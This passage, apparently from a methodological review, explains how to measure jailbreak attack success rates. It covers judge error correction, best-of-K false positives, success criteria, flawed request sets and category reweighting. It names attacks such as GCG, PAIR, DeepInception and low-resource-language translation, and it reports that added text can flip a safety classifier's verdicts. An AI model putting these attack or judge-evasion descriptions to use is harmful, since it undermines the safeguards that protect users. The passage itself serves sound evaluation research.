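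*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* calls its success rates conservative lower bounds because the judge missed more harmful answers than it wrongly flagged harmless ones. The same calculation shows that this depends on the true success rate. Both error rates are about 13%, so the errors cancel when the true rate is 50%. The measured rate is a lower bound for the labeled sample, where about 72% of responses were harmful, but it would be too high for any model or prompt type with a true rate below 50%.

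### Why a weak judge leaves a wide interval

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies every error in the numerator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + \alpha^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

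where *n* is the number of responses the judge scored, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of real failures and real successes in a separate human-labeled sample. The first term on top is the ordinary sampling error of the reported rate. The other two come from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly.

With 200 scored responses, 50 labeled examples of each kind and a true rate of 50%, the margins are:

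| TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | ±9 points |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | ±17 points |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | ±59 points |

In the last row, the interval covers every possible rate, so correcting the estimate gains nothing. Scoring more responses wouldn't help much either, because most of the variance now comes from the 100 human labels.

An ordinary confidence interval around the uncorrected rate ignores the judge's errors, so it looks more precise than it is. In simulations with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, Lee and colleagues found that this interval almost never contained the true rate, except when that rate was near the point where false positives and false negatives cancel out. Intervals that accounted for the judge's uncertainty contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

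The formula also gives a negative rate when the reported rate is lower than the estimated FPR. Such a result is best read as compatible with a true rate of zero, and the useful number is then the upper end of the interval.

### Why multiplying by precision is not enough

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) both suggest a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false positives but leaves out every success the judge missed, so the result equals TPR · α.

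On Gao's data, this method gives 44.1% for the HarmBench classifier, close to the true 45.3%, because the classifier missed very few successful attacks. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gives 7.9%. Gao acknowledges that the method does not correct for low recall.

Precision also depends on how often the attack succeeds, so it does not carry over from one test to another. Suppose the HarmBench classifier kept the same TPR and FPR on a target with a true attack success rate of 5%. It would report about 20%, and only a quarter of its positives would be real. Multiplying that 20% by the old precision of 83.5% would give 17%, while the formula with TPR and FPR would give the correct 5%. Lee and colleagues show that this advantage is general as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both datasets, which is a strong assumption for jailbreaks.

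### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with the same 50 AdvBench requests, which gives 150 request-model pairs per attack. They scored the results with three evaluators. The first, keyword matching, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second, a fine-tuned classifier from the Generation Exploitation study, gives each answer a risk score and counts anything above 0.5 as a success. The third is Qwen3-30B, which follows the StrongREJECT instructions to judge whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was.

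| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
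| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Mean of the eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource-language attack translates a request into a language that is rare in training data and translates the answer back. It ranks first under two evaluators and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna answers that the classifier's scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as successful attacks.

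None of the three evaluators is always the strictest. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3 counted 56 out of 150. Qwen3 even counted more persuasion successes on Vicuna than keyword matching did, 50 out of 50 compared with 46. That can happen when an answer includes a stock refusal phrase and then complies.

The language, persuasion, rewriting and PAIR attacks produced several responses per request, and the evaluators handled these differently. Keyword matching counted a request as a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase, and Qwen3's highest score across the responses was used, but the classifier scored only one response, which a separate model had picked. Some of the gaps between evaluators on these four attacks may therefore come from how responses were selected. The other four attacks produced one response per request, so selection can't explain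 why DeepInception's success rate was 66%, 0% or 37% depending on the evaluator.

There are other reasons not to treat the Qwen3 column as the truth. Nobody had checked Qwen3 against human labels in this setting. It also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranks first in that column, and guided the search in PAIR. The attacks had different budgets, the targets were three small open models, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment. The table shows how much the choice of evaluator matters, but without human labels for individual responses, we can't tell which evaluator is right or calculate a TPR or FPR.

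A judge's false positive rate (FPR) may vary widely between attacks. Against Llama 2, keyword matching counted 46 of the 50 translated requests as successful attacks, while Qwen3 counted one. If Qwen3 was right, keyword matching was wrong on at least 45 of the other 49, an FPR of about 92% or more. On single answers to the unmodified requests, keyword matching counted no successes against the same model, so its FPR was zero. That rate would have been useless for correcting the translation attack's results.

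### Error rates that depend on the attack and the target

Schwinn and colleagues compared four automated judges with human labels. They used 100 HarmBench requests, four open models and five attack methods, including plain repeated requests, GCG, PAIR and BoN. Labelers scored responses from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. For the comparison, the researchers balanced the data so that half the responses for each attack and model were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

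The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing the cutoff would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

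These results look far worse than Gao's for the same classifier, partly because of how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. They first ran everything through the fine-tuned StrongREJECT evaluator and sent human labelers only the responses it flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The "coin flip" in the title therefore describes the judges' accuracy on responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, not on all of a target's responses.

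Because of this design, the labels show what share of StrongREJECT's positives were real (its precision), but not how many harmful responses it missed, so the study can't give its recall or a full correction. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied reported rates by precision, BoN went from the most successful attack to the least successful in their main example. This is good evidence that false positives inflated BoN's rate more than the other attacks' rates, but weaker evidence about the attacks' true order.

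The sample counts also need checking before anyone reuses them. The two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to the 6,642 in the abstract, but the total appears elsewhere as 6,442. More importantly, the 1,437 harmful responses are described as 78% of the dataset, but they make up 22% of 6,642. The 22% figure also fits better with the paper's description of fewer responses at each higher harm score. A reported attack success rate of 90% would shrink to 20% if StrongREJECT's precision was 22%, but only to 70% if it was 78%. Counting the released labels would settle which figure is right.

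*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) provides data on both false positives and false negatives, because one author read and labeled all 1,040 responses that GCG had produced on 520 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. By those labels, the attack succeeded on 22 requests (4.2%) against Llama-2 and 26 (5.0%) against Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier found 17 of the 22 successes but only 10 of the 26, mostly because it did not count fake news and fake reviews from Llama-3 as successes. Its overall success rates were 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, which makes Llama-3 look much safer. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-3 look less safe, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama-3 refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

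Correcting both models with the same error rates would make the HarmBench comparison worse. Across the two models, the classifier's TPR was 27 of 48 and its FPR was 6 of 992. Putting these values into the formula gives 6.9% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3, which widens the gap and still puts the models in the wrong order. Using separate error rates for each model recovers 4.2% and 5.0%, but this is guaranteed because those error rates come from the same responses.

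*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that when two models are corrected with one shared set of judge error rates, any real difference between their rates biases the comparison, and this bias grows as TPR − FPR shrinks. In one test on biology questions, the shared correction produced a confident result with the wrong sign.

The style of an answer is one source of such differences. In Gao's tests, putting a refusal sentence in front of an unchanged harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of the language-model judges' correct "harmful" verdicts, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. A target that tends to apologize before complying would therefore look safer under some judges. With access to the classifier's weights, however, Gao found added text that reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts, so a judge with a low error rate on ordinary answers may still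 be inaccurate when an attack optimizes against it.

### How false positives add up over attempts

A small FPR matters more when an attack gets many attempts at each request. Suppose the target never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, each independently of the others. By the best-of-*K* formula, the chance of at least one flag in 100 responses is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. The measured success rate in a best-of-100 test would therefore be about 63%, when the true rate is zero. With Past-Tense's budget of 20 attempts, it would be about 18%.

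The false rate is highest when the judge's mistakes are independent. If they fall on the same few requests every time, the rate stays closer to 1%.

Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of the 50 unmodified requests, at temperature 0.8. With one response per request, the attack success rate had been 0% under all three evaluators. With 100, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. A false positive rate of only 0.7% per response would by itself produce the 50%.

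However, some of the successes were probably real. After reading the responses, the authors judged that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. They call this an informal estimate based on one author's subjective criterion, but it is much closer to Qwen3's figure than to the 100% from keyword matching. Some of the answers that passed the keyword test were incoherent text containing words from the request.

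The error rates in the correction formula must therefore describe the unit that the ASR counts. A TPR and FPR measured on single responses can correct a one-shot rate but not a best-of-100 rate, for which the relevant FPR is the chance of wrongly counting a whole request as a success. Stopping at the first flagged response also leaves only one flagged response per request to check. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several. If 22% of flagged responses were real successes and the errors were independent, a request with one flagged response would have a 22% chance of at least one real success, and a request with five would have a 71% chance.

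### Label a sample and correct the rate

A team that still has its responses can correct the rate as follows.

1. For each combination of attack and target, draw one random sample from the responses that the judge counted as successes and another from those that it counted as failures.
2. Have at least two people label both samples by the written success criterion, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the attack.
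3. Combine the results according to how common the two verdicts were in the full test.
4. Calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels as well as from the requests.

For step 3, let *a* be the share of sampled positives that the labelers confirm and *b* the share of sampled negatives that they find to be real successes. The corrected rate is

$$\hat\alpha = \mathrm{ASR}\cdot a + (1-\mathrm{ASR})\cdot b$$

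Suppose a judge counts 120 of 400 one-shot responses as successes, a rate of 30%. The labelers confirm 45 of 60 sampled positives, so *a* is 75%. They find 4 real successes among 100 sampled negatives, so *b* is 4%. The corrected rate is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.04, or 25.3%. The same numbers imply a TPR of about 0.89 and an FPR of about 0.10, and the earlier formula also gives 25.3% with those values.

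Calculating the TPR directly from the sample counts would overstate it in this example, because the team sampled half of the judge's positives but only about a third of its negatives. The labelers found 49 real successes, and the judge had marked 45 of them positive, which would give a TPR of 92%. Weighting each group by its size in the full test corrects the estimate.

The judge's negatives need checking too, even though most of them are refusals. If labelers find no real successes among 100 sampled negatives, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, which could raise a reported success rate of 5% by almost three percentage points. *Jev-as-a-Reward* uses a design that needs less labeling. Refusals made up 94.5% of one group of responses, so the team labeled refusals and substantive answers separately and weighted the results by each type's share of the group. This lets labelers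 focus on the substantive answers, where a judge is more likely to miss a success.

In the worked example, an approximate 95% interval for the corrected rate is 20% to 31%. Treating the judge as perfect would have given 25.5% to 34.5%, which is narrower but centered on the wrong value. A bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on resampled data, is easier to adapt than a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a version for a different task. Each of its 10,000 rounds resamples the test items, draws a new sensitivity (the TPR) and a new specificity (1 − FPR) from the range consistent with the labels, and recalculates the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For jailbreaks, each round should resample requests and keep all the responses to a request together. When two attacks use the same requests, each round should use the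 same resampled requests for both.

Small samples need one more adjustment. If the judge catches all 12 real successes in a sample, a simple bootstrap treats its TPR as 100% in every round. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing the error rates from beta distributions, which allow for errors that didn't appear in the sample.

For a best-of-*K* rate, the team should sample requests. If the judge counted a request as broken, the labelers read its flagged responses until they confirm one or run out. Checking a request that the judge counted as unbroken means reading all *K* responses, which may be too much work when *K* is 100. A team that checks only the requests counted as broken can still report the confirmed share as an estimate of a lower bound on the rate.

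Labeling every combination of attack and target takes a lot of work. At 160 labels per combination, eight attacks on three targets require 3,840 labels. Fiedler suggests checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models before using the same rates for several models. The same rates can be used only if the interval for the difference includes zero, but such an interval doesn't prove that the rates are equal, especially when the samples are small.

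Human labels contain errors too. In Gao's check of 80 altered responses, two annotators disagreed on five, and in two of those a refusal sentence had misled one annotator, as it had the judges. The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the labels and the criterion behind them, so a paper should report the labelers' disagreements alongside it.

### When a study has no human labels

Most published rates come without human labels. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 13 used human annotation. If the responses are public, as they are for some attacks in the JailbreakBench archive, for example, the best option is to label a sample of them.

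If they are not public, a reader can borrow the judge's error rates from another study to see how sensitive the result is to the judge, but shouldn't use them to replace the published number with a single corrected one. If a paper reports an attack success rate of 30% with the HarmBench classifier, Gao's error rates would correct it to 17%, while those from Wan and colleagues' GCG responses would correct it to 53%. Both sets of error rates come from checking the same classifier against human labels, but Gao's data had many harmful answers and difficult harmless ones, while Wan and colleagues' consisted mostly of refusals.

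A range is more honest. If the TPR is at least *L* and the FPR is at most *U*, and the reported rate lies between *U* and *L*, the true rate lies between

$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-U}{1-U}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{L}$$

before sampling error. For a reported 30%, a TPR of at least 0.8 and an FPR of at most 0.1 give a range of 22% to 38%. The limits need a reason, such as a validation study on similar attacks and targets, and the same judge instructions and cutoff. The cutoff alone can matter a great deal. On Wan and colleagues' GCG responses, one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5 reported 4.6% when a 3 was enough and 1.3% when only a 5 counted, which is the rule QueryAttack used.

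If there is no evidence for such limits, the published rate should stay uncorrected and be reported as the rate according to that judge, with the judge's name, instructions and cutoff. Comparing two rates from the same judge is safer than comparing rates from different judges, but the Llama-2 and Llama-3 examples show that it can still put two targets in the wrong order. For a best-of-*K* rate, the limits would have to hold for whole requests, and a low FPR per response does not establish that.

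## Check the request set and the definition of harm

Human labels can show whether a judge applies its success criterion correctly, but not whether two papers use the same criterion or whether the requests are harmful. Either a different criterion or harmless requests can make two success rates differ, even with perfect judges.

### Three definitions of success

Jailbreak papers define success in at least three ways. The loosest criterion counts any answer that isn't a refusal, which keyword matching is meant to detect. A stricter one requires the target model to make a real attempt at the task, as in AdvBench's original definition. The strictest requires specific harmful content that someone could use.

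The StrongREJECT scoring instructions turn the strictest criterion into a number. A judge decides whether the response is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score, as Nguyen and colleagues write it, is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

The two ratings total between 2 and 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 gives a score from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success, so the ratings must total at least 7.

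Nguyen and colleagues note that the thesis behind their study left the rescaling out of the written equation, although the scores in the thesis do run from 0 to 1. If someone averaged the raw ratings and kept the 0.5 threshold, the strictest criterion would become the loosest, because the lowest possible average is 1 and every answer that wasn't a refusal would pass.

Suppose a request is for instructions for a dangerous procedure. The target agrees to help and describes the main stages in general terms, but leaves out the materials, quantities and settings. The response is a success under the first criterion because the target didn't refuse, and under the second because it attempted the task. If the judge gives the response 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, it scores (2 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.375 and fails the third criterion.

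| Response | Did not refuse | Complied | Specific and usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeats the request | Success | Failure | Failure (*s* = 1, *c* = 1, score 0) |
| Gives a general outline | Success | Success | Failure (*s* = 2, *c* = 3, score 0.375) |
| Gives detailed, believable instructions | Success | Success | Success (*s* = 5, *c* = 4, score 0.875) |

An answer can be convincing but wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) used a criterion that also requires factual accuracy to re-examine responses that four existing datasets had labeled as successful jailbreaks, and found a substantial fraction of them invalid.

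### When a disagreement is not a mistake

The same paper calls these cases disagreements with the original labels rather than errors, because nobody independently established which label was right. A label is wrong only if it violates the criterion the judge was supposed to apply. Labeling the general outline a success is correct if the criterion is compliance, but wrong if the criterion requires specific and usable content.

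A judge can therefore be accurate and still measure something other than what the reader cares about. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 attacks using 160 requests, which Chouldechova and colleagues reused, and had GPT-4 judge the responses. GPT-4 was instructed to count any relevant content, including mere willingness to help, as providing what the request asked for. It agreed with the majority of three human labelers on 94.84% of 640 responses. This is good evidence that GPT-4 applied the team's criterion much as the labelers did, but it doesn't show that a willing answer is harmful.

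Differences between judges' success rates often reflect both different criteria and judging mistakes. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, scored about 5.3 million responses with both the HarmBench classifier and the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge. Success rates were lower under StrongREJECT, as its stricter criterion would suggest, but the gap varied widely and reached 25% for some attacks. Beyer and colleagues treat this variation as bias in the judges. The stricter criterion could also explain some of it, because an attack that produces vague answers should lose more successes under that criterion. Only human labels could separate the two explanations. Either way, subtracting a fixed number of points can't convert one judge's rates into the other's.

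A team that has kept its responses can convert its attack success rate to a stricter criterion by relabeling a sample of the successes. Suppose an attack gets compliance on 60% of requests in a one-shot test, and labelers find specific, usable content in 40% of a random sample of those successes. The estimated rate under the stricter criterion is 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%. If the compliance labels are correct, the team doesn't need to relabel the failures, because any response with usable content also counts as compliance.

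### Requests that are not harmful

The request set can be wrong even when the criterion is clear. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined five companies' usage policies into 16 categories of violation and collected ten requests for each. Two people checked that every request violated the policy for its category. The baseline rate (the success rate with no attack) still ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B.

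Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the policies. One request in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

They also compared the ten "political activities" requests with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographics. Answering one of the requests would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering the other two would clearly not violate it.

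Most of the problems came from wording. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign scripts, without naming a candidate or an audience. A model that says yes and asks for details has not produced any campaign material, but the judge's instructions counted willingness. Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation and asked for more information on the two that were not violations.

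Chu, Liu and colleagues concluded that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often with political requests, at rates above 0.80, "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition". The audit undermines that conclusion because most of the answers may not have broken the rule. But it covers only one category in this depth, and its seven borderline cases are debatable. Some depend on whether general advice counts as "facilitating" campaign work, and others on whether generic campaign material counts when it isn't aimed at a specific group.

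### Policies that differ between developers

The same answer can also be a violation for one company's model and not for another's. In the policies that Chu, Liu and colleagues collected, only OpenAI and Microsoft explicitly listed political activities, and only OpenAI and Meta listed failing to disclose the use of AI. An unlisted category could still fall under a company's general ban on illegal use. But if a test counts political answers from Meta's Llama models as jailbreaks, it may be applying a rule that OpenAI listed and Meta did not.

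Beyer and colleagues recommend including only content that most or all developers consider harmful, because they think robustness research should measure how hard it is to make a model depart from its developer's intentions, whatever those are. They point out that AdvBench falls short of this recommendation because it includes drug questions about acts that are illegal only in some places.

Judging each model by its own developer's policy is the right standard for comparing how well developers enforce their rules. It is less suitable for measuring how much harmful material a model will produce, because a developer could avoid a bad result by permitting the material. A paper should therefore say whether it judges responses by a shared policy, each developer's own policy or a separate definition of harm.

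Differences between policies do not explain all the high baseline rates. All five companies listed impersonation, but the baseline rate for that category averaged 0.88 across the eight models. Either many of those requests are harmless too, or the models did break the rules. Someone would have to read the requests and answers to find out which.

### Why a high baseline is a warning

A high baseline is a finding about safety only if it comes from weak safeguards in the model. It can also come from harmless requests or from a judge or criterion that is too lenient.

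The category figures help narrow this down. These are averages over the eight models, and the middle column also averages over the attacks:

| Category | Rate under attack | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI usage disclosure | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Impersonation | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Political activities | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Adult content | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Well-being infringement | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Unauthorized professional advice | 0.64 | 0.78 |
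| Malicious software | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Physical harm | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Terrorist content | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 0.38 | 0.06 |

The first six categories account for about three quarters of baseline successes. Without them, the average baseline would fall from 0.41 to about 0.15. In all six, attacks succeeded less often on average than asking directly, so the rate under attack mostly measures how much an attack interferes with an answer the model would have given anyway.

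Llama 2 7B's baseline was 0.31 on these requests but zero on the 50 AdvBench requests that Nguyen and colleagues used, even under keyword matching, the loosest criterion. A lenient judge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The settings also differed, but the requests are probably the main cause.

Weak safeguards are a more likely explanation for Vicuna's results, since its makers added no specific safeguards when they fine-tuned it. According to Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen3 judge, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 24% of the same AdvBench requests, while the other two models gave none.

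A paper should report the baseline for the same target, judge and attempt budget as the attack, broken down by category. It should also report how the two results overlap on individual requests. Suppose a target gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests without an attack and 70 with one. The results might overlap like this:

| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer without the attack | 35 | 5 |
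| No harmful answer without it | 35 | 25 |

The attack succeeded on 35 (58%) of the 60 requests that the target had handled safely. Neither the 70% rate nor the 30-point difference shows this. The 58% is useful for describing what the attack adds on one target, but not for ranking targets, because each target would be scored on a different set of requests. To rank targets, it is better to remove the harmless requests for every target and report the rates before and after.

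### Reweight the categories to one mix

Even if every request is harmful, the mix of topics affects the success rate, as the MLCommons figures showed. Suppose an attack's true success rate against one target is 10% on cyber requests and 80% on adult-content requests. The same attack on the same target would have an overall rate of 45% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80%) on a set split evenly between the two topics, but 24% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80%) on a set with 80% cyber requests and 20% adult-content requests.

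To remove this difference, choose one set of weights and apply it to both studies:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_w = \sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{ASR}_c$$

Here ASR<sub>*c*</sub> is a study's success rate in category *c*, and *w<sub>c</sub>* is that category's weight in the common mix. The weights add up to 1. Both studies give 45% with equal weights and 24% with 80/20 weights.

This requires each study's success rate in every category for the same attack and target, and both studies must define the categories the same way. An overall rate and the number of requests per category are not enough, because an overall rate of 24% on the 80/20 set could come from category rates of 10% and 80% or of 30% and 0%. If a paper publishes its results for individual requests, readers can sort the requests into categories themselves. Chu, Liu and colleagues publish a table of rates by category for each model, but it averages over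 attacks, and the rates for individual attacks appear only as heatmaps. With ten requests per category, a single request can change a category's rate by ten points.

The mix of requests can determine which target looks safer. Suppose a second target has attack success rates of 30% on cyber requests and 40% on adult-content requests.

| Mix | First target (10% and 80%) | Second target (30% and 40%) |
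|---|---|---|
| Half cyber, half adult content | 45% | 35% |
| 80% cyber, 20% adult content | 24% | 32% |

The best weight for each category is its share of the harmful requests that a deployed model receives, if anyone has that data. Otherwise, a paper should show whether its ranking holds under several plausible sets of weights.

Reweighting categories doesn't equalize how hard the requests are within them. One paper's cyber requests may ask for general explanations while another's ask for working code. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Because difficulty can also differ between categories, the higher rate on adult content in the example doesn't prove that the target is weaker on that topic.

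### Duplicates and subsets

Near-duplicate requests unintentionally give some topics more weight. Chu, Liu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench, while *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) counts "several dozen" that are equivalent to asking how to build one. Even the lower count is 4.6% of the 520 requests, so a developer could lower its model's attack success rate on AdvBench by up to 4.6 percentage points by blocking attacks on this one topic. Near-duplicates also make the set seem larger than it is, because attacks on them tend to succeed or fail together.

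AdvBench also contains requests that no text model can fulfill, such as one for a music video promoting gun violence. Under the loosest criterion, a response that merely agrees to make the video would count as a successful attack.

The 50-request subset reduces the duplication, but its success rate estimates something different from the rate on all 520 requests. Anyone with individual results for the full set can calculate the rate on the subset. The reverse isn't possible, so a comparison between the two should use the 50 shared requests.

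Other subsets are harder to reconstruct. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests from larger sets, often with little or no explanation of how they chose them. Some researchers select harder requests, which changes the attack success rate, and others want to save computing time. Beyer and colleagues argue that using a subset saves less time than it seems to, because later researchers have to rerun every earlier method on their own subset. They recommend using the full set or a fixed subset that the benchmark's creators define.

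*Benchmark of Benchmarks*, the code audit by Chu, Shen and colleagues, found that only 61% of the 31 benchmarks came with a guide to their data. The audit did not examine whether the requests were harmful, so a benchmark whose code runs perfectly could still have the flaws that Chouldechova and colleagues found.

Many request sets are also narrow. Beyer and colleagues note that they contain mostly short, single-turn English requests, and that AdvBench's requests are highly repetitive. They suggest this helps explain why simple rewordings, such as Past-Tense, work so well. If they are right, a low baseline on AdvBench is partly due to the models' familiarity with its phrasing.

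### Public test sets

Developers can train on public requests, deliberately or by accident, and the material is easy to find. Hong and colleagues collected 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources in a public dataset. Chu, Shen and colleagues found 1,803 responses to attacks, 940 of them marked as successful, in plain text files in the JailbreakBench archive.

Training a model on a benchmark's requests makes it refuse them, but the refusals may not carry over to new requests. Suppose attacks succeed on 30% of new requests, and the developer has trained the model to refuse half of the benchmark's requests every time. If attacks succeed on 30% of the other half, the measured success rate will be 15%.

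There is evidence that defenses can fit the details of a test this closely. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a defense trained against GCG, an attack that tries to make a model begin its answer with a fixed phrase supplied by the benchmark. R2D2 held up fairly well against other attacks that used the same phrases, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less.

A developer may not have trained on a benchmark's requests even if they are public. A better check is to write new requests on the same topics, with similar wording and difficulty, and keep them private. If attacks on a model succeed much less often with the public set than with the new one, the public rate probably understates how often they succeed with unfamiliar requests.

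### What a flawed set is still good for

A flawed request set can still track change in one model, provided that the requests and the rest of the setup stay fixed. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are harmless and the model always answers them. If the measured attack success rate falls from 50% to 40% between versions, the rate on the 80 harmful requests has fallen from 37.5% to 25%. The measured rates are too high and the measured drop is too small, but the direction of the change is correct.

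Beyer and colleagues defend imperfect sets more broadly, arguing that small sets make research affordable and that 50 requests can be enough to show a large effect. They also cite work in which models' scores on 100 questions, chosen to represent a general knowledge test of more than 15,000, closely predicted their scores on the full test. But an undocumented subset of AdvBench may not represent the full set.

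The reply fails if the new version was trained on the test set. Chouldechova and colleagues use this case to show that repeating the same procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. The reply also fails if the new version starts refusing harmless requests. In the example, refusing all 20 harmless requests would lower the measured rate from 50% to 30% without making the model safer. A separate set of harmless requests, like the 100 in JailbreakBench, would reveal these refusals.

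A fixed set of requests is therefore useful for comparing versions of one model, as long as the developer keeps those requests out of training and also tracks refusals of harmless requests. Using a fixed set doesn't make the attack success rate comparable with another paper's rate on different requests.

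## Extract the rates and put them on a common scale

Pooling starts with a table that has one row for each published rate. In *Chapter 10* of the Cochrane Handbook, the standard guide to reviews of medical research, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise against starting with the statistics, because a meta-analysis can mislead badly if reviewers haven't settled which studies belong in it.

A workable rule for jailbreaks is to include a rate if the paper states how many harmful requests one attack succeeded on against one named target, with a known attempt limit and a known judge. A number copied from earlier work counts only once, under the paper that reported the original test.

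### The extraction sheet

| Field | What to record | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and total | *x* and *n*, counted in requests | Exclude, unless the rate and *n* give *x* |
| Target | Model, exact version, system prompt, defenses, test date | Exclude if the model has no name; otherwise code the gaps as unknown |
| Access | Text only, token probabilities or full weights | Unknown |
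| Attack configuration | Variant, helper model, number of variants tried, how the authors chose one | Unknown |
| Attempt budget | Target responses allowed per request | Exclude |
| Temperature | The target's setting | Unknown |
| Output length | Maximum tokens per response | Unknown |
| Request set | Name, subset and size | Exclude |
| Judge | Model or rule, instructions, cutoff, what it sees | Exclude if the judge is unidentified |
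| Success criterion | The definition the judge applies | Exclude, unless the judge's instructions show it |
| Baseline rate | Same target, judge and budget, no attack | Unknown |

A missing field rules out a study if readers can't tell what the rate measures without it. For example, a 60% rate reported without an attempt budget could be a one-shot rate or a best-of-100 rate. Temperature and output length can shift a rate, but a row is still usable without them. Missing values should have their own category, "unknown", because filling in a common default would be a guess.

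Excluded rates should go in a separate list with the reason for each exclusion. If they are much higher or lower than the included rates, the eligibility rule has affected the result.

Several of these fields are easy to get wrong. The call counts that Hong and colleagues log for each attack can include calls to helper models and judges, so a paper's "queries per request" may not be its attempt budget. Hong and colleagues also exclude unlabeled responses, so *n* can be smaller than the request set. When they rejudged identical outputs, the HarmBench classifier's verdicts depended on the description of the harmful behavior it received, so the judge's input belongs on the sheet. The test date matters for hosted models because the provider can change them.

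Most papers give a percentage instead of a count. Multiplying it by *n* should give nearly a whole number, as 88.0% of 100 does. QueryAttack's 82.18% of 520 is 427.34, so that row would list the nearest count, 427, with a note.

### An interval for one rate

If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests, the usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 81.7% to 98.3%. This method works poorly for rates near 0% or 100%. The interval extends above 100% for 49 successes out of 50 and has no width for 50 out of 50, even though 50 successes don't prove that the attack never fails.

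The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible true rate instead of the observed one. With *p̂* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

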